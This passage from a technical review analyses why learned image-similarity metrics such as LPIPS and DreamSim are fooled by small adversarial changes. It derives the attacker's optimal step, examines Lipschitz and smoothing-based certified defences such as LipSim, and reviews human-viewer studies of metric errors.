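Many of the attacks above change each pixel only slightly, and for small changes the response of LPIPS or DreamSim follows a simple formula. The formula explains why false differences and missed differences tend to occur in the same metric, and it gives the change an attacker should choose. It also suggests a provable defence, which is to limit how strongly the network can respond.

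### One formula for both errors

Both metrics are squared distances between feature vectors, up to a constant factor. The LPIPS distance between $x$ and $y$ is exactly $\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2^2$, where $\phi(x)$ stacks every layer's weighted, normalized features, each divided by $\sqrt{H_lW_l}$, into one vector. The DreamSim distance is one minus the cosine between the two images' joined feature vectors. If $a$ and $b$ are those vectors scaled to length one, then $\|a-b\|_2^2=2-2\,a\cdot b$, so the DreamSim distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|a-b\|_2^2$.

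Now add a small change $v$ to the image. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each colour value. To first order the features move by $Jv$, so

$$\|\phi(x+v)-\phi(x)\|_2^2\approx\|Jv\|_2^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

Any such matrix has perpendicular directions in pixel space, each with a stretching factor called a singular value. A change of length $t$ along a direction with singular value $s$ gives a squared distance of about $t^2s^2$. If $s$ is large, a tiny change can give a large distance, which is a false difference when people hardly notice the change. If $s$ is close to zero, a large change can give a small distance, which is a missed difference when people do notice it.

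For an image with only two colour values and $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, a change of 0.1 in the first value gives an unsquared feature distance of 1, while the second value has to change by 10 to give the same distance. Suppose that people notice a change in either value once it reaches 1, and that an engineer treats any distance above 1 as a visible difference. The metric then flags invisible changes between 0.1 and 1 in the first value and misses visible changes between 1 and 10 in the second. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the first error, but the second value can then change by 100 before the metric flags it. Rescaling the metric has the same effect as moving the threshold, so only a change in the ratio of the singular values would help with both errors.

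Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, represent this ratio as a shape. Small changes at distance $r$ from an image form an ellipsoid, whose half-axis along a direction with singular value $s$ has length $r/s$. For pixel error, the shape is a sphere. On one test photograph, they compared colour changes with blur of equal pixel energy and found that the LPIPS (VGG version) contour was 1.61 times as long in one direction as in the other. This elongation is mild, and quality databases contain changes like blur and colour shifts.

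Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Linearity* that if an encoder outputs fewer features than the image has colour values, some directions have a singular value of exactly zero, so changes along them have no first-order effect on the output. The number of such dimensions is at least the difference between the two counts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and ResNet-50, one of their encoders, outputs 2,048 features, so at least 148,480 dimensions, or 98.6%, have no first-order effect. The argument also applies to DreamSim, which condenses an image into one vector much shorter than the list of pixel values. It doesn't apply to the VGG version of LPIPS, whose first block alone produces 64 features per pixel. LPIPS may still have directions to which it hardly responds, but that would have to be checked by measurement.

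A direction with a small singular value, to which a metric barely responds, does harm only if people are more sensitive to it than the metric is. Saini and colleagues' own metric, JLD, keeps only 64 directions out of 384 in the early features of a vision transformer. At least 89% of pixel directions leave its main term unchanged to first order, yet on average over four databases it agreed with human ratings better than the 15 metrics they compared it with. On one photograph, strong colour noise and strong JPEG compression produced nearly the same pixel error, but viewers rated the noisy version 4.47 and the compressed one 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 9. JLD also favoured the noisy version, with a distance of 0.129 against 0.516 for the compressed one.

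Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested this on people in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $J^\top J$. If human vision worked like the model with a little noise added to its features, the smallest change people could detect along a given direction would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. They computed the directions with the largest and smallest eigenvalues and measured how large a change along each had to be for people to see it. At deeper layers of the VGG16 classifier, the changes predicted to be least visible generally became easier for people to see, which is the pattern that leads a metric to miss visible differences.

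They also fitted 13 layer weights of VGG16 to a database of human quality ratings, producing a metric quite similar to LPIPS. Its correlation with held-out ratings was 0.84, but its extreme directions predicted human thresholds somewhat worse than those of the unfitted network's early layers, and much worse than those of a 12-parameter model of early vision whose correlation was only 0.82. A good score on ordinary distortions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the extreme directions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, make the same point about networks in general, that two networks can represent ordinary pictures in much the same way and still respond very differently to small distortions.

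### How uneven LPIPS is

Kettunen and colleagues measured the spread of eigenvalues for LPIPS and for E-LPIPS, their variant that averages LPIPS over random transformations of the two images. They computed the extreme eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which determines how the distance grows because the gradient vanishes at distance zero. For a squared feature distance, this matrix is $2J^\top J$. They divided every eigenvalue by the mean, so the factor of two cancels and 1 is the average response. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

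| Mean over 10 images | LPIPS | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4,540 | 375 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.00000552 | 0.00855 |
| Condition number | 112,000,000 | 25,600 |
| Skewness of the eigenvalues | 87.5 | 24.1 |

The mean eigenvalue is also the average response to random noise of a fixed small size. A change along the most sensitive direction therefore raises the LPIPS distance about 4,540 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. Testing a metric with random noise would almost never reveal this sensitivity.

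Eigenvalues describe squared distances, so the square root of the condition number compares lengths. It is about 10,600 for LPIPS and 160 for E-LPIPS. A change along LPIPS's least sensitive direction would therefore have to be about 10,600 times as long as one along its most sensitive direction to produce the same LPIPS distance. The contour that Saini and colleagues drew for LPIPS, with its ratio of 1.61, came from two everyday distortions. The extreme directions are not these two, and an optimizer can find them because it follows the gradient instead of a list of distortions. The higher skewness for LPIPS indicates that more of its eigenvalues are close to zero, with a few very large ones.

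These measurements cover only ten images, and the smallest eigenvalues were hard to compute for a metric with random parts. Kettunen and colleagues therefore took the smallest eigenvalues and the condition numbers from images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the other rows from images of 400 by 400, which is one reason why dividing the first row by the second doesn't give the third. For the small images they also weakened E-LPIPS by not randomly dropping features and by using a fixed set of 256 transformations. Larger sets gave better results, so the full E-LPIPS is probably more even than the table shows. The gap is more than three orders of magnitude, so these problems are unlikely to reverse it, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

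The formula is also reliable only for small changes. A change 10,600 times as long as a barely measurable one may exceed the range of valid colours, and the features may not keep moving in a straight line over such a distance. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested how far the approximation holds for several image encoders by adding random changes of increasing size and measuring the ratio of the features' squared movement to $\|Jv\|_2^2$. For trained networks, the ratio started near 1, rose above 1 at intermediate sizes, which means a network can respond more strongly to a moderate change than its local behaviour predicts, and then fell at larger sizes.

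They averaged over random directions, but an attacker chooses particular ones, so the test doesn't show how far the formula holds along an attack. It does give a hint about defences, because in networks with adversarial training the predicted squared response was about 2,000 times smaller and the peak occurred at changes 10 to 30 times as large. Kettunen and colleagues likewise treat their eigenvalues as supporting evidence for E-LPIPS and claim no guarantee from them.

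### The best step for an attacker who must stay close

The Jacobian also determines the best change an attacker can make to an image while keeping it within a given LPIPS distance of the original. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives this change for an attack on an image classifier. Its version of LPIPS uses the unsquared feature distance and omits the fitted channel weights.

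Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and let $\eta$ be the distance allowed for one step. To first order, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta.$$

More distance always allows more gain, so the best step uses the whole allowance and $\|J\delta\|_2=\eta$. At the best point, the gradient of the goal must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint. The gradient of $g^\top\delta$ is $g$, and the gradient of $\delta^\top J^\top J\delta$ is $2J^\top J\delta$. Hence $J^\top J\delta=c\,g$ for some positive number $c$, and

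$$\delta^*=c\,(J^\top J)^{-1}g,\qquad c=\frac{\eta}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}.$$

The step along each of the perpendicular directions is proportional to the gradient in that direction divided by the square of the singular value. If the metric is one-tenth as sensitive to one direction as to another, and the loss rises equally fast along both, the attacker should move a hundred times as far along the first.

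The two-value image makes the effect plain. With $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, $g=(1,1)$ and $\eta=1$:

1. $J^\top J=\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$, so $(J^\top J)^{-1}g=(0.01,\,100)$.
2. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(0.1,\,10)$, which has length 10.0005.
3. Dividing by this length gives $\delta^*\approx(0.001,\,10)$.

Almost the entire step changes the colour value that barely affects the metric, and it raises the loss by about 10. Moving the same distance by changing only the other colour value would change that value by only 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.1. An attacker with an L2 limit would have changed both values equally, because the loss depends equally on both.

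The missed-difference attack by Kettunen and colleagues, which moves a photograph $a$ towards an unrelated photograph $b$, has the same structure. It increases closeness to $b$, whose gradient at $a$ points along $b-a$. The best first step is therefore proportional to $(J^\top J)^{-1}(b-a)$, which gives the most weight to the parts of $b$ that LPIPS responds to least. The opposite attack, which raises the LPIPS distance under an L2 limit, should start along the direction with the largest singular value.

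The formula needs $J^\top J$ to have an inverse. If some singular value is zero and the gradient has a component along the corresponding direction, the first-order problem has no maximum, because the attacker can move arbitrarily far in that direction without changing the distance to first order. This is normally the case for a metric like DreamSim. Only higher-order effects and the valid colour range then limit the step.

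Even when the inverse exists, it is too large to compute for a real network. Laidlaw and colleagues solve $J^\top J\delta=g$ approximately with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $J^\top J$ with a vector. They estimate $Jv$ by running the network on the image and on a copy shifted slightly along $v$, then multiply by $J^\top$ using backpropagation. After each step of the attack, they bring the image back inside the distance limit.

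### LipSim's guarantee

If large singular values cause false differences, a designer can try to cap them. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs, meaning $\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le\|x-y\|_2$ for all $x$ and $y$. The singular values of its Jacobian are then at most one at every image. LipSim, a metric by Ghazanfari and colleagues, combines a 1-Lipschitz network, features of length one, and the cosine distance that DreamSim uses.

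Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to image $x$ and leaves the other image, $z$, alone. Because the features have length one, the distance is $d(x,z)=1-f(x)\cdot f(z)$, and the proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}|d(x+\delta,z)-d(x,z)|&=\bigl|\bigl(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\bigr)\cdot f(z)\bigr|\\&\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\,\|f(z)\|_2\\&\le\|\delta\|_2.\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third uses the Lipschitz property and $\|f(z)\|_2=1$. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found $\delta$, so a better optimizer can't break it.

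The bound is tighter between an altered copy and its own original. The cosine distance is half the squared distance between features, and the network can't stretch differences, so the copy's distance is at most $\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$, or 0.5 at L2 radius 1. Under attack at that radius, DreamSim distances averaged 0.6, while Ghazanfari and colleagues found LipSim distances close to zero under the same kind of attack. The two scales may not be comparable, however, because a network that can't stretch differences may also place unrelated pictures closer together.

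The same argument protects a 2AFC choice. Let $p$ be the version that the metric places closer to the reference $x$, and let $o$ be the other. The margin is

$$M=d(x,o)-d(x,p)=f(x)\cdot\bigl(f(p)-f(o)\bigr).$$

Changing the reference by $\delta$ can lower the margin by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(p)-f(o)\|_2$. The choice therefore can't flip while $\|\delta\|_2$ is below the certified radius

$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(p)-f(o)\|_2}.$$

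If the margin is 0.1 and the features of the two versions are 0.4 apart, the certified radius is $0.1/0.4=0.25$. Ghazanfari and colleagues report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This triplet counts as certified at the first radius but not at the second, although it may well withstand attacks there. An earlier, general result for Lipschitz classifiers divides the margin by 2, whatever the two versions look like, so it would certify a radius of only 0.05.

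LipSim has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, each of a type that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole stack can't either. The last step has to give the features length one. LipSim adds a constant vector to make the features long, then moves them to the nearest point of the unit ball. This move never increases the distance between two vectors, and it gives length exactly one if the vector was at least that long before. If the vector is shorter, the metric returns no answer, but this never happened on the NIGHTS triplets. Dividing the features by their length instead would break the guarantee, because it magnifies differences between short vectors. For example, features of length 0.1 would grow tenfold.

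The three transformers inside DreamSim are not 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues used distillation, training their own network to reproduce DreamSim's features. They trained it on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, including copies with altered brightness, contrast and colour. They then tuned it on NIGHTS with the same kind of loss used for DreamSim, but with a margin of up to 0.5 instead of 0.05, because a wider margin gives a larger certified radius.

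The certified score in the table is the percentage of triplets on which LipSim agrees with the viewers and provably keeps its choice under any change to the reference up to the given L2 radius.

| Dataset and training margin | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, 0.2 | 85.58 | 62.88 | 35.36 | 11.18 |
| NIGHTS, 0.5 | 82.89 | 66.39 | 44.90 | 23.46 |
| BAPPS, 0.5 | 74.29 | 31.20 | 15.07 | 6.77 |

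A wider training margin costs almost three points of ordinary accuracy on NIGHTS and doubles the certified score at the largest radius. DreamSim scores 96.2% there without an attack, so the guarantee costs about 13 points in all. Croce and colleagues think this loss calls LipSim's practical value as a metric into question. The certificates are much weaker on BAPPS, which LipSim was not tuned on. (The BAPPS scores rest on votes rounded to a single winner, so they don't match BAPPS scores elsewhere.)

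The certified radii are also very small. The smallest, an L2 radius of 36/255, equals a change of 36 brightness levels in a single colour value. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 0.09 of a level per value, and the largest radius, 108/255, is 0.28. If values can change only by whole levels, an attacker within the smallest radius could alter at most $36^2=1{,}296$ of the 150,528 values by one level each. The L-infinity limit of 4/255 that Croce and colleagues use allows an L2 change of about 6.1, which is 43 times the smallest certified radius and 14 times the largest.

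Better training can raise the scores, but the design limits how large the certified radius can be. The features of the reference have length one, so the margin $f(x)\cdot(f(p)-f(o))$ can't exceed $\|f(p)-f(o)\|_2$, and the certified radius can't exceed 1. Even if the preferred version had exactly the same features as the reference, the radius would be only half the feature distance between the two versions. A certificate of this form therefore can't cover the L2 radius of 3 at which other experiments attack these metrics. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such networks, describes this as a general difficulty, because a useful method needs large certificates as well as a known Lipschitz constant.

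LipSim scores higher under actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. The version that scores 85.58% without an attack still scored 82.89% under APGD at radius 0.5, though only 11.18% of the triplets have a certificate at radius 0.42. Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy and attacks give only an upper limit, so the wide gap between them leaves LipSim's true robustness uncertain.

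### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee without a special network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If an answer has probability $p$ under the noise, a change of L2 size $\epsilon$ can't lower its probability below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

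where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a yes-or-no answer, the majority stays the same as long as this value is above one half, which gives a certified radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.32.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, which are short codes for finding copies of known pictures. The matcher decides whether a query matches a stored reference, and the attacker may change only the query. If the smoothed matcher reports a match, every alteration within the radius still gives a match, so the attacker cannot evade detection with changes that small. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to feature encoders and proves that a robustness score, after transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$, is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$. Smoothing thus uses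 noise to limit how fast an output can change, which LipSim does with special layers.

A majority vote does not work for outputs that are not yes-or-no answers. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead runs a function on many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball, measured by a chosen distance $d$, that contains at least half of the outputs. It then uses the normal-distribution bound to find a radius $R$ such that more than half of the outputs still fall within $R$ of the original centre after an attacker makes any change of at most $\epsilon$ to the input.

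The smallest ball around the new centre also holds at least half of the outputs, so the two balls must share a point $y$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two centres is at most the distance from the old centre to $y$ plus the distance from $y$ to the new centre. The first distance is at most $R$, and so is the second, because the new ball is the smallest one that holds half of the outputs and the ball of radius $R$ also holds half. The smoothed output therefore moves by at most $2R$. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, and using the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others as the centre instead raises the bound to $3R$.

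LPIPS breaks the triangle inequality because it is a squared distance. Take three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances between neighbours are 1 and 1, but the squared distance between the ends is 4. Squared distances satisfy only the weaker rule

$$d(a,c)\le\gamma\bigl(d(a,b)+d(b,c)\bigr),\qquad\gamma=2.$$

Each use of the rule brings in another factor of two, and the practical bound grows from $3R$ to $\gamma(1+2\gamma)R=10R$.

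Ghazanfari and colleagues call the result excessively loose, but much of the increase comes from LPIPS being a squared distance. Its square root is an ordinary distance between feature vectors and obeys the triangle inequality. Squaring a bound of three times the radius gives nine times the squared radius, which is close to ten. Kumar and Goldstein's method loses a factor of about three in feature distance with or without the relaxed triangle inequality.

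A more important limit is that the LPIPS experiment certified an image generator, not LPIPS itself. Kumar and Goldstein smoothed the generator and proved that a small change to its 128 input numbers could move the generated picture only so far in LPIPS distance. The proof assumes that LPIPS measures visible differences correctly. If LPIPS misses one, two pictures within the certified distance may still look quite different. To protect a metric itself, an engineer would have to smooth its feature extractor. That would be slow, because each certificate for the generator used 2,000 samples to find the centre and 10,000 more to bound the change, and took about three minutes on one graphics card. LipSim needs only one pass through the network per image. The smoothing guarantee also holds with only 99% probability.

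### Why an upper bound leaves missed differences open

A Lipschitz bound limits the largest singular values but not how small the others may be, so a metric can satisfy the bound and still miss real differences between images. For example, a metric that gives every image the same feature vector of length one is 1-Lipschitz, and the three-line proof applies to it. No attacker can make it produce a false difference, because it returns a distance of zero for every pair of images, even when the images differ.

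LipSim's certified 2AFC scores exclude this useless metric, because its margin would always be zero. But they don't cover images outside the certified radius, where missed differences occur. The images from Kettunen and colleagues' missed-difference attack lie far from their sources in pixel space, so no certificate for changes of a fraction of a brightness level applies to them. Even for false differences, the guarantee holds only when the L2 change is small, so an image shifted by one pixel can still receive a large distance.

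Guaranteeing that a metric misses no large difference that people see would require a lower bound on its distance, and L2 is the wrong measure to base that bound on. A differentiable network that condenses an image into fewer features than the image has colour values has directions with singular value zero, so its distance cannot be proved to grow at least in proportion to the L2 change. Such a bound would also be undesirable, because it would force the metric to report a large distance for the shifted stripes. A useful lower bound would require the distance to be large whenever people see a large difference, but this cannot be proved without a formula for what people see, and there is none.

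## What studies with human viewers show

Researchers have to check a metric by showing people pictures and asking what they see, because no formula can supply the answer. The results depend heavily on how the researchers choose the pictures. LPIPS closely matches viewers' answers on pictures made without regard to the metric. But viewers have disagreed with metrics that score well on ordinary tests when an optimizer chose the pictures to expose a metric's errors, although most of this work concerns metrics other than LPIPS.

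### Which attacks people notice

The main evidence in favour of LPIPS comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who wanted to use it to limit attacks on image classifiers and tested whether it predicts which attacks people notice. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an ImageNet photograph and its attacked copy in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two pictures were the same or different.

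The study covered seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. When the two pictures were identical, viewers still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The table gives the percentage of "different" answers for the attacked pairs, with L2 limits converted to colour values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
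|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | each colour value, by up to 2, 4 or 8 levels | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L2 | all colour values, up to a total length of 2.4, 4.7 or 9.4 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG | the frequency components that JPEG stores | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| stAdv | the positions of pixels | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| ReColorAdv | the colours, by recolouring the image | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| PPGD | anything within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
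| LPA | anything within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14 | 27 | 45 |

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these percentages with the mean distance each metric gave to the same pairs. LPIPS with AlexNet features had the highest correlation, $r=0.94$, ahead of SSIM and L2. This is a good reason to prefer LPIPS to L2 for estimating roughly how noticeable a recolouring attack is compared with a warp or pixel noise.

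The same data help address a weakness in the attack experiments on metrics. Ghildyal and Liu's experiments and those on DreamSim relied on the assumption that viewers' earlier votes still held after the attack. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, viewers answered "different" only 7 percentage points more often for L-infinity changes of up to four levels than for identical pictures. This supports the assumption for the experiments with limits near 4/255. At eight levels, the limit in the newer BiRQA benchmark, viewers answered "different" 39% of the time, so the assumption is much weaker there. The L2 radius of 3 used against DreamSim falls between the small and medium limits in the table, if the images are the same size.

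This support is indirect because the noise in the study targeted classifiers, each trained to resist the attack used against it. Noise that targets a metric may look different. Viewers may also notice more when they can study two pictures side by side than when they see each for a second.

### Average agreement and worst-case agreement

A correlation of 0.94 seems hard to reconcile with attacks that defeat LPIPS on most images, but the two results measure different things. Let $v(x,x')$ be the share of people who would call $x$ and $x'$ different. For each attack $a$ at each strength, the study estimated an average,

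$$V_a=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim a}\bigl[v(x,x')\bigr],$$

and compared it with the average LPIPS distance for that attack. The guarantee that an LPIPS limit of $\varepsilon$ offers depends instead on the worst pair it allows,

$$W(\varepsilon)=\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}v(x,x').$$

A metric can get every $V_a$ right and still allow a $W(\varepsilon)$ of one. False differences also have a worst case, the largest distance the metric gives to any pair that people can't tell apart.

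Seven attacks at three strengths give only 21 averages, each over about 133 pairs if Laidlaw and colleagues divided the pairs evenly. If everyone could see the change in one of those 133 pairs and the other 132 looked identical, the share of "different" answers would rise from 4.1% to 4.8%, a difference too small to notice in a plot of 21 points.

Part of the correlation also comes from the study design. Strengthening any attack makes it more visible and raises almost any distance, including L2. LPIPS correlates better with viewers' answers than L2 does because it puts different kinds of change on a common scale, whereas L2 distances vary widely between attacks that are about equally visible. This advantage doesn't depend much on what the network has learned, since LPIPS computed with an untrained network also correlated better than L2.

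Five of the seven attacks searched for changes that fool a classifier, under limits unrelated to LPIPS, so nothing directed them toward the changes to which LPIPS is most or least sensitive. Their images are more varied than those in a quality database, but they are still a sample of images made for a purpose other than testing LPIPS.

### Attacks with LPIPS as the limit

The other two attacks, PPGD and LPA, did use LPIPS as their limit. PPGD, or Perceptual PGD, takes the steps derived from the Jacobian in the previous section. LPA, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximizes

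$$\mathcal{L}(x')-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss. The penalty is zero inside the limit, so the attacker can use the whole allowance for free. LPA starts with $\lambda=0.01$, runs the search, and multiplies $\lambda$ by ten whenever the image has ended up outside the limit. After five rounds it moves any image that is still outside back to the limit.

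If LPIPS measured visibility exactly, two attacks that reached the same LPIPS limit would be equally visible. At a limit of 0.5, viewers answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs. Correcting for false alarms with $(p-0.041)/(1-0.041)$, where $p$ is the share of "different" answers, gives about 5% and 24%. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 133 pairs for each attack, its standard error would be below 5 percentage points even if the five answers on every pair agreed. PPGD's images may have ended up further inside the limit than LPA's, which would account for some of the gap.

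LPA was also much better at fooling the classifier, so the stronger search produced more visible changes under the same LPIPS limit. This would be consistent with an optimizer exploiting differences that LPIPS doesn't capture, though the study wasn't designed to test that. Laidlaw and colleagues call LPA's images imperceptible at this limit, which is hard to reconcile with 27% of answers being "different".

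However, 73% of the answers were "same", so the LPIPS limit kept most of these attacks from being obvious at a glance. But both attacks were designed only to change the classifier's answer, and changes that people barely see are often enough to do that. Kettunen and colleagues' attack, which pulls a photograph towards an unrelated one while keeping LPIPS low, is a harder test. Nobody appears to have published a study in which a panel of viewers judged images of that kind for LPIPS or DreamSim. Such a study would also need a finer question than "same or different", because "different" covers both faint noise and a picture of something else.

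### Letting an optimizer choose the pictures

Vision researchers had a method for testing worst cases ten years before LPIPS. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out that no collection of pictures can cover the space of images. Taking one sample from each orthant, the many-dimensional version of a quadrant, would require $2^N$ pictures for an image of $N$ pixels, or $2^{4096}$ for a grey patch of 64 by 64 pixels. They therefore test two metrics on the pictures where the metrics disagree most.

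The procedure starts from a noisy copy of a reference image. It holds one metric's distance from the reference fixed and searches for the images that the other metric rates best and worst. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the metric held fixed and $g_2$ the gradient of the other, each step follows

$$g=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{g_1\cdot g_1}\,g_1,$$

which removes the part of $g_2$ that would change the fixed metric. With $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(3,4)$, for example, the step goes along $(0,4)$. A small correction along the fixed metric's gradient then restores its exact value. Viewers see the two resulting images beside the reference and pick the better one. If they clearly prefer one, the fixed metric is wrong about at least one of the two, because it rates them as equally far from the reference. The metrics then swap roles.

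Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared error and SSIM this way, using 10 reference images and 10 noise levels, which gave 200 pairs. Five viewers, one of them an author, judged every pair twice. At low noise levels they were guessing. At middle and high levels they told apart the pairs with equal squared error much more reliably than the pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better metric by this test. In one example from the paper, two images have the same squared error, but one has very high quality and the other has lost many important structures.

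At high noise levels, the viewers disagreed about the pairs with equal SSIM. Two badly damaged images can have different faults, and people may weigh these differently. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) treats such judgments as comparisons in a space with several dimensions. In its model, each image produces a slightly random impression on every trial, and the viewer picks the candidate whose impression is closer to that of the reference.

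A clear human preference can refute a metric, but failing to find one proves little, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum. Wang and Simoncelli also concede that the images can be highly unnatural, in which case one might restrict where the metric is used instead of rejecting it. That restriction works for grading ordinary compressed photographs, but it does not help when the metric is used against an attacker, who chooses its input images.

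### Testing the extreme directions

Berardino and colleagues needed only one model at a time. They added its eigen-distortions, the small changes that it predicts to be most and least noticeable, to six photographs. Viewers saw the original and the distorted version for one second each and picked the more distorted one. Over 120 trials per distortion, the experiment adjusted the strength of the change to find the threshold $T$ at which a viewer was right 75% of the time. The score of a model is

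$$D=\text{mean of }\ln\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}}$$

over viewers and photographs. If people need 20 times as much of the change that the model calls least noticeable, $D$ is about 3. If they see both changes equally well, it is zero, and the model's strongest prediction has failed.

Nineteen viewers tested models fitted to a database of human quality ratings. A four-layer network with 436,908 parameters agreed best with held-out ratings, with a correlation of 0.86. However, its eigen-distortions predicted viewers' thresholds significantly worse than the eigen-distortions of a 12-parameter model of early vision did. A simplified version of the 12-parameter model also predicted thresholds better than the network, although its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74.

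The experiment tested the similar metric built on VGG16, but not LPIPS itself. Thresholds describe only changes that are just becoming visible, so the results apply to how a metric measures small changes to an image, not to cases where it assigns a small distance to grossly different images.

Later papers have extended these methods, mostly without a panel of viewers:

- Feather and colleagues compute a pair of distortions on which a whole set of models disagrees most. They scale the two until one model responds equally to both, then look at whether both are equally visible. For two of their four models of early vision, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible.
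- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) ran a maximum differentiation contest between LPIPS and its own metric, LASI. The results are qualitative. The images optimized against both metrics had artefacts, smoother ones in the case of LPIPS.
- *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) fixed the PSNR and minimized several perceptual distances in turn, including DISTS and its own metric, IEM. Minimizing the other metrics left unnatural artefacts even at 25 dB, a root mean square error of about 14 brightness levels, while IEM kept the structure of the picture at much lower PSNR.

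In the maximum differentiation tests of LASI and IEM, each metric's own developers compared it with rival metrics on example images. Such images can show that a metric has failures, but they are weak evidence that the new metric has fewer.

### Metrics as training targets

Training a network to lower a metric's output can also exploit the metric's errors, though less aggressively than an attack does. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tested 17 metrics in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. Starting from noise or a compressed copy of a photograph, they changed the pixels to minimize the metric's distance from the original. Every metric's score improved substantially, but for many the final image looked worse than the starting one. MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales) and DISTS were among the metrics that recovered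 the original. Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to metrics discarding information, which lets many different images share the best score.

In one study, researchers selected 11 metrics and used each to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. Twenty-five viewers then compared the outputs on 20 test images, two at a time with the original between them. Viewers preferred the outputs of networks trained on LPIPS (VGG version) or DISTS in three of the tasks. In noise removal, MS-SSIM and mean absolute pixel error did better. Even without an attacker, networks trained on LPIPS left some noise in smooth areas, apparently because the metric doesn't distinguish it from plausible texture.

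LPIPS also ranked the 11 networks in much the same order as the viewers did, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86 across the tasks. DISTS was the only other metric to exceed 0.60. Many metrics that predict quality ratings well were worse training targets than mean absolute error. MS-SSIM agrees with the ratings in existing databases far better than mean absolute error does, but its advantage as a training target was not statistically significant in any task.

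These results support using LPIPS as an optimization target, but the optimization was mild. Every network had first trained on mean absolute error, so it already produced sensible pictures before it began optimizing LPIPS. Each network also had to learn one procedure that lowers the distance across thousands of images, whereas an attacker can tailor the change to a single image and a single set of weights.

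Optimizing images more strongly for a metric can reverse the metric's relation to quality. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) reports a test of a preprocessing step designed to raise metric scores and applied before compression. The 531 participants preferred the images without it. Human ratings fell as the scores of the targeted metrics rose. The mismatch was largest for VIF, an older formula based on information theory, and smallest for DISTS.

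## Tests of E-LPIPS, which averages over random image transformations

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS (the E stands for "ensemble") in the same paper that exposed the weaknesses of LPIPS through attacks. E-LPIPS keeps the backbone's original weights. It alters both images in the same random way, measures the LPIPS distance, and averages the result over many such alterations. To fool it, an attacker needs a change that works on most of the altered versions. In their own tests, this reduced the effect of attacks about fivefold. Nobody appears to have published a later white-box attack on E-LPIPS, so these tests are still the main evidence. Stronger attacks have broken similar defences for image classifiers.

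### How E-LPIPS computes a distance

E-LPIPS builds on the VGG version of LPIPS. One evaluation works like this:

1. Draw a whole number $s$ from 1 to 8, with probability proportional to $1/s^2$, and shrink both images by that factor. About 65% of draws give $s=1$, which leaves the size unchanged.
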